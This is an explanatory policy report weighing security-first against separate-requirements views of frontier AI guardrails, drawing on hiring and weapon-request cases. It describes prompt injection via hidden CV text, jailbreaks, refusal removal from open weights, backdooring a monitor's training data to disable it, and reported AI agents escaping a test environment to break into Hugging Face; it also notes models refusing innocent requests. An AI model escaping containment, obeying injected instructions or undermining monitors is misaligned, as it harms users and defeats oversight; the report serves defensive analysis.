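# How security requirements relate to safety and fairness guardrails for frontier AI

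## What do security, safety, fairness and guardrails mean for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them, such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that send email or run programs for a user. Governments, customers and developers expect these systems to be secure, so that attackers cannot steal them, tamper with them or turn them against their users. They also expect the systems to be safe, meaning that they do not cause serious harm, and fair to the people they affect. A guardrail is any measure that keeps a system within set limits, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or restricting who may log in.

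Executives, policymakers and academics disagree about how security, safety and fairness fit together. Some hold a security-first view, in which security must be in place before anyone can rely on safety and fairness measures. Others hold a separate-requirements view, in which each of the three needs its own goals, tests and responsible bodies. The disagreement is partly about substance and partly a result of engineers and officials using the terms in several incompatible ways.

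Suppose a company pays for access to a frontier model and uses it to screen job applicants, a case that shows most of the differences between these terms. The model scores each CV against the job description and passes the best ones to a recruiter. The same model, sold through the same service, can answer chemistry and biology questions well enough that it could help someone make a weapon. An applicant may lose out unfairly without any attack taking place, whereas the person who wants a weapon intends harm from the start.

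### Unintended harm and intended harm

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two concepts by intent. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data and conditions of use. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system keeps its secrets, keeps its contents unaltered and keeps running under attack. A security problem therefore requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

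They illustrate the difference with a message *m* that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. She also sends a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message with a public formula (a cyclic redundancy check). Bob receives a message *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares the result with S. If noise has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob will know not to trust the message he received.

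The checksum is useless against a forger. Eve can intercept Alice's message, write her own, compute its checksum with the same public formula and send both to Bob, whose check will pass. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold. Eve cannot compute the right S for her forgery without *k*. The checksum is a safety measure against noise, which does not adapt to the check. Security requires the authentication code because an attacker like Eve can adapt to the check.

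The analogy leaves out a case that bears directly on fairness, in which Alice writes the wrong message and both checks still pass. Similarly, if a screening model has learned from old hiring records to favour men, a fully secure connection will deliver its biased scores unaltered. Lin and colleagues classify such faults as safety problems. Their examples include a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of embedded biases and, conversely, a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but vulnerable to remote hacking.

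Other writers use "safety" much more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review issued by the British government's technology department, defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Under this definition, the weapon-maker is a safety problem. The report reserves "security" for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) likewise includes building secure systems among the tasks of AI safety research.

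Lin and colleagues trace the broad use of "safety" to the field's history. The people who began writing about AI safety in the mid-2000s worried about hypothetical machines far more capable than humans, and they used "safety" to mean protecting humanity from such machines, whatever the cause of the danger. Another profession handled defence against human attackers. Lin and colleagues think this vocabulary no longer suits the field, since accidents and attacks require different tools and experts.

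Lin and colleagues' distinction is hard to apply to the weapon case, though. If the user disguises the request with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails forbid, the user has attacked the system and security has failed. If the user simply asks and the model answers, the intent is just as bad, but the user has not bypassed any guardrail. Lin and colleagues accept that misuse often lies where safety and security meet. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) calls a problem one of safety when no party is malicious and one of security when at least one is, but he too considers the line blurry. Models sometimes refuse innocent requests, so ordinary users learn to push back with lines such as "I will get fired if you don't help", and an honest user who does this looks much like an attacker.

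From here on, this report uses "safety" in the broad sense of not causing serious harm to people or the world, with or without an attacker. Security means protecting an AI system, including its weights, data, infrastructure and behaviour, against deliberate attack. The two overlap. For example, a jailbreak that yields a weapon recipe is a failure of both.

### Three things that people call security

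One meaning of "security" is protecting a model's weights, and the computers and data around them, from theft and tampering. The weights are the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. Most of this protection is ordinary cybersecurity. An intruder who breaks into the provider's machines could steal the weights like any other confidential file. Tampering can also start before the model exists, through data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves.

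A rival can copy much of a model's ability without breaking in to steal its weights. In what Rescorla describes as adversarial distillation, the rival sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reported such attempts by Chinese laboratories, including more than 3 million exchanges by Moonshot AI. That is a small amount of traffic for a large provider, since OpenAI was reportedly serving over 2 billion queries a day in 2025.

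"Security" can also mean keeping a model's behaviour within limits when the input is hostile. A user may get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, without stealing or altering its weights. The attacker can also be a third party who hides instructions in material the model will process, which is called prompt injection. For example, a job applicant might add white text to a white page of their CV, telling the company's model to give them the top score. If the model follows the instruction, the applicant has manipulated the company's screening without breaking into its account.

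Security can also mean national security, the protection of a state against its enemies. An AI system may be something the state needs to protect, a weapon that others could use against it, or an advantage over a rival country. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) links the change to a view of technology as national power and reports that the institute would now focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Bias was explicitly out of scope. Securing the screening company's model in both of the other senses may do nothing for national security, and a ministry working on national security may never examine how the model treats applicants.

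Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and readers have to infer from context which is meant. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that this ambiguity often makes it unclear what kind of risk a Chinese text is about. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may be concerned about AI systems escaping human control, about hackers, or about both, but an English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

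### Fairness

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people of different groups, as measured by a stated metric. A model that screens applicants for a welding job can justifiably score qualified welders above unqualified ones, but it has a fairness problem if it scores equally qualified men and women differently. The metric has to be stated because several reasonable ones exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same system.

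The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three sources of bias: the habits of institutions and society, statistical errors such as unrepresentative samples, and the ways people perceive and use a system's output. It notes that each can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. A system can also be unfair when its predictions are roughly balanced across groups. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, gives the example of such a system that people with disabilities cannot use.

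That framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with separate entries for "safe", "secure and resilient" and "fair – with harmful bias managed". (The others are valid and reliable, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and privacy-enhanced.) Lin and colleagues, by contrast, treat bias as part of safety. NIST also says that the characteristics influence one another, and gives "highly secure but unfair systems" as one undesirable outcome. It is revising the framework, so the list may change.

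### How a request passes through the guardrails

Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, as a service hosted on the provider's own machines. This lets the provider put several guardrails between the customer and the model, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth. The layers are meant to be independent, so that if one fails the others still work. Suppose the screening company's software sends the request "Score the applicants in this folder for the post of laboratory technician."

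First, the provider's servers confirm that the request comes from a paying customer with valid credentials, count it against a usage limit and log it. The provider can search the log for signs of abuse and close the account if it finds any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some misuse is hard to detect and that enforcement can shut out people doing legitimate safety research.

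An input filter then screens the text before the main model processes it. The filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model. It lets through a request to score technicians but should block a request for how to synthesize a nerve agent.

The main model then processes the text. Its guardrail is a trained tendency to decline certain requests. During development, the provider adjusted the weights to produce this tendency, using examples and human ratings of the model's answers. Providers also construct jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. Unlike the filters, this guardrail is part of the model, and the model sometimes answers requests it was trained to decline. Many requests also have no obviously right response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans against biological attack, which could come from a student,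 a planner or an attacker.

The model needs a tool to open the folder, but it cannot run one directly. As Rescorla explains, a program called an agent wrapper sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns structured text that names a tool. The wrapper runs the tool and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. Tool permissions are the limits on what the wrapper will run. If the wrapper can read CVs and write scores but has no tool for sending email, a hidden instruction to email the applicants' data to a stranger cannot be carried out. The CVs enter at this stage, so an input filter that screens only the customer's request does not check them.

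Last, an output filter screens the answer before it reaches the customer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filters are among the more effective safeguards, though they require extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

These layers serve the three goals very unevenly.

| Layer | Security | Safety, in the weapon case | Fairness, in the hiring case |
|---|---|---|---|
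| Account check | Slows copying by mass questioning; shuts out known abusers | Can connect a series of suspicious questions to one customer | Nothing |
| Input filter | Can catch some jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Can stop the question before it reaches the model | Nothing by default; a company could use one to strip out names and photographs |
| Trained refusal | Resists some jailbreaks and injections | Declines the question | Little in itself, though the same kind of training can shift how the model scores different groups |
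| Tool permissions | Cap the damage when an attacker has taken over an agent | Keep the model from ordering materials or running equipment | Can leave the final rejection to a recruiter |
| Output filter | Can catch confidential text on its way out | Can stop a recipe that got through the earlier layers | Catches an insult, but not a low score |

The last column has little in it because the layers, apart from the account records, examine one request or one answer at a time. A weapon recipe can be recognised on its own, but a single score of 61 doesn't show whether the scoring is unfair. Any unfairness would lie in the pattern across hundreds of applicants, and it shows only when somebody compares the groups. Leaving the decision to a recruiter helps less than one might hope, because people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

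These guardrails also depend on the developer hosting the model. The weights of an open-weight model are published for anyone to download, so users can run it on their own machines without the account check or either filter. The trained refusal comes with the weights, but Rescorla reports that people can reverse it with little loss of ability, and that versions of popular models without refusals already circulate widely. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same.

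### What "security is the foundation" can mean

The claim that security is the foundation for safety and fairness has at least three readings, and people slide between them.

Security can be seen as a logical precondition for the other guardrails, because nobody can rely on them without it. If an attacker can switch off a model's refusal to provide weapon recipes, the refusal offers no assurance against that attacker. Lin and colleagues accept a weaker claim, that robust security is "often foundational for reliable safety", and credit the idea to Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that risk management needs both. But they also argue that safety problems can weaken security. Propagandists can exploit a model with predictable biases, and a model that accepts input too readily is easier to hijack with a prompt injection. They conclude that neither security nor safety can make up for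 a lack of the other.

Whether security is a precondition of this kind depends on the threat model, which states who might attack, with what access and skill, and to what end. In the weapon case the user is the attacker, and the precondition is strong. In the hiring case an applicant might tamper with a CV, so fair treatment of the other applicants depends partly on security. But most of what could go wrong for them involves no attacker, and even perfect security would not correct a biased score. NIST draws "valid and reliable", rather than security, as the base for the other characteristics, meaning roughly that the system does its job.

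A second reading is that security work should come first. The best argument for this order is that some losses are permanent. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a developer who plans to add protection later may have nothing left to protect. But security can be a precondition without being the first thing built. A house needs locks before its owner can safely leave it, yet builders put up the walls before they fit the locks. Lin and colleagues, who compare safety to a building's structure and security to its locks and guards, want architects to plan for both from the initial design.

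The phrase can also mean that security teams should have the larger budget and the final say when goals conflict. Security does sometimes conflict with other goals. Openness about how a model works helps people find its faults, but it can also reveal its weaknesses to attackers. Training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. In the hiring case, an auditor who suspects bias may ask for access that the provider's security staff would rather refuse. According to NIST, analysis can show that such trade-offs exist and how large they are, but the choice between them depends on the values that matter in the setting.

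## Why do some hold that security must come first?

The security-first view comes from safety engineering, the discipline behind the approval of railways, offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants, where people sum it up as "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Writers on AI have since added arguments about copying, lead times, incentives and the order of research. Some of these arguments support treating security as a precondition for relying on anything else, some support starting work on it early, and some support giving it more money or the final say.

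### Origins in safety engineering

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) examines how the possibility of an attack affects a system's safety case. It outlines a case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate. The top claim is that the pump delivers its service acceptably. The supporting claims are that staff have configured the pump correctly, its users know how to work it, the delivered pump is equivalent to the one engineers evaluated, and it will cope with later events such as a failed part.

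The original case considers only benign events. Attacks may make the hazards more likely but do not change what they are, since an overdose harms the patient whatever its cause. The claim about delivery must allow for tampering in the supply chain. The claim about later events must allow for attackers who improve while the pump's defences stay the same, which may shorten its working life. Bloomfield and colleagues also add new claims, for example that the pump does not leak information useful to an attacker. They conclude that a significant part of the case must address security explicitly.

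The British government's National Protective Security Authority has adopted the slogan. Its *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the impact of security. Guidance from the University of York applies the idea to vehicles that use machine learning. An attacker who feeds false data to the program that sets the vehicle's speed could crash it into obstacles that its sensors had correctly detected.

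Read strictly, the slogan means that security is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the claim "system is safe and secure" into issues that concern only security, only safety, or both. Control Global's *Secure-by-design is not the same as safe-by-design* makes this point against the American cybersecurity agency CISA, arguing that industrial equipment also faces earthquakes, supply problems and physical threats, and that specialists too often treat cybersecurity in isolation. Extra security controls can even reduce safety, because they may make a device less reliable or less available when someone needs it.

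Safety engineers have mostly replied by doing the two jobs together. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional body, published a framework for a joint argument in SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025). In its home field, then, the slogan supports security as a precondition and gives no reason to finish security before starting on safety. (Bloomfield and Stroud also worked at Adelard, a company with its own software for building such cases, so they had a commercial interest in the method.)

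The safety-only issues probably make up a larger share for a frontier model than for a pump. Engineers can specify what a pump should do. Rescorla notes that AI models can misbehave and cause serious damage with no attacker involved, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate this risk.

### Security as the bottom layer

In *Security-First AI*, Tallam (2025) proposes a hierarchy in which security, meaning the protection of data, models and the systems that process them, is the "bedrock" for safety, transparency and ethical governance. In the three phases Tallam proposes, an organisation first hardens its infrastructure, then adds safety mechanisms such as accountability rules, and then continues to improve both, using measures such as how much accuracy a system loses under attack and how quickly it recovers.

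Those who put security first argue that damage to a lower layer of a system spreads to the layers above it. If someone has poisoned the training data, the model will be unreliable however good the ethical guidelines around it are. Tallam extends the argument to the records people use to check a system. Anyone who compares a hiring model's scores for men and women needs logs that no intruder has altered, so a fairness audit also depends on some security.

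However, Tallam's phases are hard to separate. The paper describes security as a continuous process, so the first phase never ends and safety work cannot wait for it. Some of the recommended defences also change the model during training. Adversarial training, for example, adds hostile inputs to the training data so that the model learns to withstand them. A developer has to plan this alongside safety training because both adjust the same weights. Tallam also calls security and safety "fundamentally interdependent", which is hard to reconcile with ranking one above the other.

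Tallam partly answers this by saying that security comes first because safety and ethics depend on it, not because they matter less. But Tallam also recommends using the hierarchy to allocate resources. Supporting that recommendation would require comparing the harm from attacks with the harm from accidents and bias, which Tallam does not do. The paper surveys other people's attacks and defences and reports no original experiments. Tallam works at a company, Sentinel.AI, as well as at the University of California, Berkeley, and has published a design for an AI threat-detection system.

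The industry makes a more careful claim. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are the leading developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* on security practices holds that the safety of advanced AI "cannot be assured without robust security practices". An unprotected model might happen to do no harm, but its developer could not give anyone good grounds to expect that. On this view, security is a precondition in nearly the same sense as in the pump's safety case.

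The brief counts protection against "misuse and exploitation" as part of security, as well as protection against theft and loss. This definition includes much of safety, which makes the claim that security must come first easier to defend but less informative. The practical advice is mostly ordinary cybersecurity, such as encrypting the weights, giving each employee the least access the job requires, and having at least two administrators cooperate on critical operations. These measures would not show whether a model scores one group of applicants unfairly.

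### Can anyone govern a technology that others can copy?

Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, set out four arguments for the security-first view in *Why Security Comes First*, a post written shortly before the Trump administration took office in January 2025. He defines a technology as secure if nobody can steal or tamper with it, and as safe if it causes no accidents, and he admits that these narrow definitions simplify. If a thief used a stolen model to make a weapon, Brundage would count that mainly as a security failure.

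Brundage first argues that a government can set rules for a model in one company's data centre, and the company can refuse requests or switch the model off, but neither has that control over a stolen copy. Regulators and safety researchers may not even know whom to talk to. He adds that nobody can make a model controllable while outsiders are tampering with it or poisoning its data.

However, rivals can also gain a model's abilities without stealing the model. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told the US Congress in June 2026 that adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, passes on the abilities without the safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Employees also change jobs and take ideas with them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from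 the research organisation RAND, list 44 ways an attacker could obtain a developer's technical know-how, many of them through people rather than computers. They also report that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, matching one of today's models two years from now would take an eighth of the computing power, and a rival might not need to steal anything.

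Brundage addressed these objections in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). He conceded that companies probably cannot keep most of their algorithmic secrets, since a person can memorise one and pass it on in a sentence or two, and he narrowed the goal to protecting weights. Weights are very large files, and almost nobody needs direct access to them to use a model. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying it would take a thief at least 23 days. Brundage compares weights to the private keys behind secure websites, which companies routinely protect even though billions of people rely on them. He also thinks distilled copies will sometimes fall short of the original, so a thief would still want the weights.

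A limit on outgoing data does little against tampering. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that training requires large amounts of outside data. An attacker could hide a backdoor in the data used to train the program that monitors a powerful model, and so disable the monitor without stealing anything. The author expects this kind of sabotage to be much easier than theft once companies have reasonable defences. The author also estimates that competitors could be less than a year behind the leading company, even if nobody steals its weights.

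The copying argument therefore supports security as a precondition only until others can build an equally capable model. Until then, protecting the weights keeps the most capable model under the control of people whom a government can regulate.

### Do data centres take longer than models?

Brundage's second argument is that secure chips, secure data centres and background checks on staff take years to put in place, longer than the gap between one generation of models and the next. He also cited experts who thought companies were years away from withstanding well-resourced attackers such as China and Russia. A company that waits until a model is dangerous enough to need such protection will therefore start too late.

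By mid-2026 the gap had not closed. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that frontier developers were at about the third of RAND's five levels of security for weights, enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a state. The post made this rating itself and notes that developers publish few details of the stronger measures they have planned. It also cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The post acknowledges some progress at Anthropic, which had begun to limit outgoing data and restrict which programs its machines can run.

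The long-lead argument doesn't apply to all security work. Meserole holds that new AI capabilities do not demand new security practices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who define levels of protection for know-how, think developers could probably start on the lowest three immediately. Anthropic's lapses in the spring of 2026 had mundane causes. In March it misconfigured a content management system, which revealed information about its Mythos Preview model ahead of schedule, and later that month it accidentally exposed source code for Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Better chips would not obviously have prevented any of these. For the top levels of protection, however, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree with Brundage and advise organisations that may one day need them to plan now for the measures that take a long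 time.

The Apollo Research post argues that protection against states would also slow safety research a great deal, perhaps more than it would slow work on making models more capable. Most promising safety research involves experimenting on the strongest model available. Under strict security, fewer researchers could access that model, they would need to wait for approval before many experiments, and they might not be allowed to take out the data they need to study its inner workings. The post still presents this as a minimal burden for a company whose technology could cause extreme harm. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests reducing the burden by applying the strictest controls first to the riskiest models that a company uses internally, such as versions without refusals.

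The lead-time argument supports starting the slow parts of security early, before anyone is sure they will be needed. It does not require delaying safety work, and by itself it does not justify giving security a larger share of the budget.

### Who pays when a model is stolen?

The third argument is that companies have weak incentives to invest in security. A company pays for its own security, while much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. The company may never discover the theft, or the public may never hear of it. A company that tightens its security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

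A company wants to protect its investment, but it will spend on a security measure only up to what the measure saves the company itself. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a measure costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the measure is worth $25 million to it (0.05 × $500 million), so the company will decline. If the theft would also cost the rest of the world $5 billion, the measure is worth another $250 million to everyone else.

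Brundage concludes that governments and the public need to press companies for better security. He also proposes lowering the cost, for instance through public funding for hardware that protects weights while a model runs, and free software designs that companies could share. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign in 2026 that the American government was about to compel action.

The same calculation applies to safety and fairness, though. When a biased model rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant bears the loss, often without knowing why, and the employer saves the cost of testing the model. Brundage acknowledges that companies have incentives to cut corners on safety too. He believes they have less incentive to invest in security, but says he "can't really do the comparison justice". Without that comparison, the argument shows that companies left to themselves will spend too little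 on security, but not that security should get more than safety or fairness.

### Could safety research wait?

Brundage's last argument is that AI systems will be able to take over more of safety research than of security work. An existing model, "if safe-ish", can help researchers design better training for the next one, but it cannot help as much with pouring concrete for a data centre or speeding up a background check. If AI will be able to help with safety later, scarce human effort does more good in security now.

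The weak point in this argument is its condition that the existing model be reasonably safe. Somebody has to make the model safe and verify that it is before anyone can trust its help with the next one, so much safety work has to happen early in any case. Security can also block that help. In its post, Apollo Research warns that strict rules might prevent researchers from using the latest untrusted models to speed up their work, and it expects this problem to grow as models come to match human researchers.

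Brundage makes only a limited version of the argument. He does not "love the idea of leaving safety until later", and he writes that "in reality we should just be multi-tasking". His case is for giving security extra attention for a few years. It concerns both the order of work and the budget, and it depends on a forecast about what AI will be able to automate.

Brundage's later work discusses safety and security together. In January 2026 he announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he objects to companies that "check their own homework on safety and security". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the paper that accompanied the launch, also covers both safety and security practices. Brundage also describes a trade-off between transparency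 and security, because an auditor needs to see confidential material that every additional reader could leak.

### What executives have said

Few executives in 2025 and 2026 have explicitly claimed that security must come before safety or fairness. Business Standard's *Altman urges firms to prioritise AI security over productivity gains* reports that in October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised companies to make understanding the security threats from AI their top short-term priority, "even more than become super productive with Codex", OpenAI's coding tool. He was talking to businesses that use AI, and he was concerned about the number of flaws that AI systems were finding in everyday software. Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's chief executive, replied that AI was only revealing bugs that programmers had left over 50 years. In the report, Altman ranks security above productivity but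 says nothing about how security, safety and fairness should rank inside a frontier model.

Tim Hudson, the president of OpenSSL Corporation, rejects one common form of the security-first view. Tarre (2026), in *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls*, quotes him as saying that if your protection depends on an adversary being unable to obtain a tool, "you do not have a security model". Hudson still considers security essential, but he wants companies to assume that weights will leak and to control what an AI system can do by limiting its permissions and outgoing connections and keeping logs that investigators can verify. Debo Dutta, the chief AI officer of the cloud software company Nutanix, told Tarre that the foundation of secure AI in business "must be built in the open".

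Several of these speakers have something to sell. OpenAI offers cybersecurity models to vetted defenders, and Altman said his advice might sound as if OpenAI had created the problem and was now telling others to pay for the solution. Oracle and Nutanix sell infrastructure with security features, and OpenSSL Corporation sells support for widely used encryption software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, sell security services to businesses. They may still be right, but their agreement is weak evidence that security deserves the largest budget.

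### When the weights are public

Open-weight models are the hardest case for the copying argument because anyone can already download their weights. If security must come first because safety and fairness measures depend on preventing copying, then nobody can rely on those measures for an open-weight model.

That conclusion is close to the truth for the person who wants a weapon, since he can run his own copy and remove its refusals, but it is too strong for the company that screens job applicants. The company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, confirm that its copy is unaltered, limit the tools the model may use and guard the applicants' files. These are all security measures, and the company's other guardrails depend on them. The company can also test the model for bias as often as it likes. In this case, "security first" means that whoever deploys the model should secure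 the system around it, and the security of the developer's data centre no longer matters.

The developer's first decision is whether to publish the model's weights. Brundage accepts that some models should be open and writes that "not every AI system should be under lock and key". But he objects that a developer with poor security doesn't get to choose, because a thief can make the decision for it. A developer that keeps its weights secure can always publish them later. This is a reason to establish security first, even for people who favour openness.

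The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that security itself requires open models. The chipmaker NVIDIA launched the alliance in July 2026 with more than a hundred partners, while policymakers in Washington were debating whether and how to restrict open models, as Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) reports. The alliance's founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, argues that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, and that relying on a few closed providers creates a few points at which everything can fail. The Linux Foundation, a partner in the alliance, reverses the usual claim that security must come first in the title of its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which makes openness the precondition for security.

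Their main example, from the same month, is a case in which safety guardrails weakened security. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models. This meant submitting real attack commands, which the providers' guardrails blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. "The attacker was bound by no usage policy", the company wrote. It switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own infrastructure to examine more than 17,000 actions.

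The example does not settle whether weights should be public. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would accept attack data, and a provider could offer one to vetted investigators without publishing its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already run such programmes. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and may not want to send evidence of the break-in to an outside provider. Rescorla concludes that the world needs both hosted and open-weight models from developers it can trust, and the alliance also says it wants both.

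The alliance is less convincing on misuse. It concedes that people can strip the guardrails from open models and replies that such risks "do not disappear in closed systems". That is true, but the risks are not equal, because the provider of a hosted model can close an abuser's account or repair a filter overnight, and nobody can do either for a copy on someone else's computer. Meserole warned Congress about distilled models whose makers release them openly and without safeguards.

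The alliance's members also have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells chips for running both open and closed models, and CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point, SentinelOne and Zscaler sell security products. CrowdStrike (2026) declared that securing the AI era "requires open models". Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, so they back both the claim that safety requires protecting weights and the claim that security requires publishing them. These claims are consistent if they apply to different models, with the most dangerous strictly protected and the rest published.

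It then matters who decides which models are too dangerous to publish. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials considering limits on open models and shifting control over AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. Such a shift would make national security the deciding consideration. Neither the copying argument nor the lead-time argument supports that, since a state can require developers to protect their model weights and still leave publication decisions to a body that also considers safety, fairness and the needs of defenders.

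## Why do others want separate requirements?

Most people who want separate requirements accept that security matters, and many accept that safety often depends on it. They object to ranking security, safety and fairness, or treating one as part of another. Accidents, attacks and unfair treatment have different causes, so a test designed to find one can easily miss the others. Computer scientists, safety engineers and lawyers have made versions of this argument, though they divide the requirements differently.

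### What each requirement protects

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Lin and colleagues separated safety from security by intent, but Qi and colleagues separate them mainly by what needs protecting. Safety work aims to keep a system from harming the world around it, while security work aims to keep attackers from harming or exploiting the system.

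Qi and colleagues apply this to a dispute about jailbreaks. Sceptics pointed out that when someone tricked a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, the instructions were naive and impractical, so the trick did little harm. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail was supposed to block the request and didn't, which is a security failure however poor the instructions were. Researchers can study that failure in its own right, and what they learn will matter more as models' answers become more dangerous.

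They also concede much to the security-first view, calling security "oftentimes" a precondition for safety. Where a failure would be catastrophic, they want security strong enough to limit the harm even in the worst case. But some attacks cause no harm outside the system. Much harm also occurs without an attack, and their examples include self-driving cars that hit pedestrians and models that perpetuate bias.

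### Average cases and worst cases

Qi and colleagues think accidents and attacks also need different kinds of analysis. The risk of accidents is fairly stable once engineers have identified it. With enough data, a developer can estimate how often common faults occur, although rare surprises remain. But attackers keep changing their methods. A fault that occurs once in a million ordinary requests may occur every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to future attacks, so security specialists prefer to analyse the worst case.

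Let L(g, x) be the harm done when a system with guardrail g receives input x. Safety training chooses g to minimise the average of L over a fixed set of inputs, such as forbidden requests a developer trains the model to refuse. Security work chooses g to minimise the maximum of L over every input an attacker could use, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A guardrail with low average harm on the fixed set can still allow very high harm on an input an attacker finds.

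The two approaches can lead to opposite verdicts on the same guardrail. Security researchers tend to dismiss a defence once a single attack gets past it. Qi and colleagues object that a filter which fails under attack may still prevent most accidental harm, because most people who come across dangerous material are not trying to bypass a safeguard. They cite earlier work on image recognition, in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still made a program more reliable on images with ordinary corruption. A team that considers only determined attackers might discard a measure like this even though it takes few resources.

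Developers can also make the opposite mistake by neglecting attackers, as Qi and colleagues complained. They searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on the model. These counts fit their complaint, but they are crude evidence.

Sometimes the two goals clash. Developers can watermark the text a model writes by adding a hidden statistical pattern that software can recognise later. This helps with ordinary users, who have no reason to remove the watermark, but much less with forgers, because in theory any watermarked text has an unmarked version with the same meaning. Qi and colleagues warn that legislators may adopt watermarking with ordinary users in mind and expect it to work against forgers too. They also cite evidence that adversarial training, as mentioned earlier, worsens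 results on ordinary inputs.

Qi and colleagues' claim that data can reveal accident rates needs qualifying. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper published by the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) points out that mechanical parts fail at random and at rates engineers can measure, but software fails systematically. A design error causes failure whenever the right conditions arise, and only a change to the design removes it. Machine learning makes this harder because designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. A developer can still measure how often common faults occur while the model's use is stable, as Qi and colleagues suggest, but that rate may not hold once customers use the model in a new way.

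### Is an aligned system a safe one?

Heidy Khlaaf is mainly concerned about a different confusion, between safety and alignment. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system's goals and behaviour match human values, and many treat it as a large part of safety. Khlaaf regards it as a system requirement, a statement of what the system is supposed to do. Safety analysts have to ask what harm could follow even if the system meets that requirement exactly.

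She gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to get into the correct lane for its next turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. In the hiring case, a model might do exactly what an employer wants by finding people who resemble the current staff, and the harm would come from what the employer wants.

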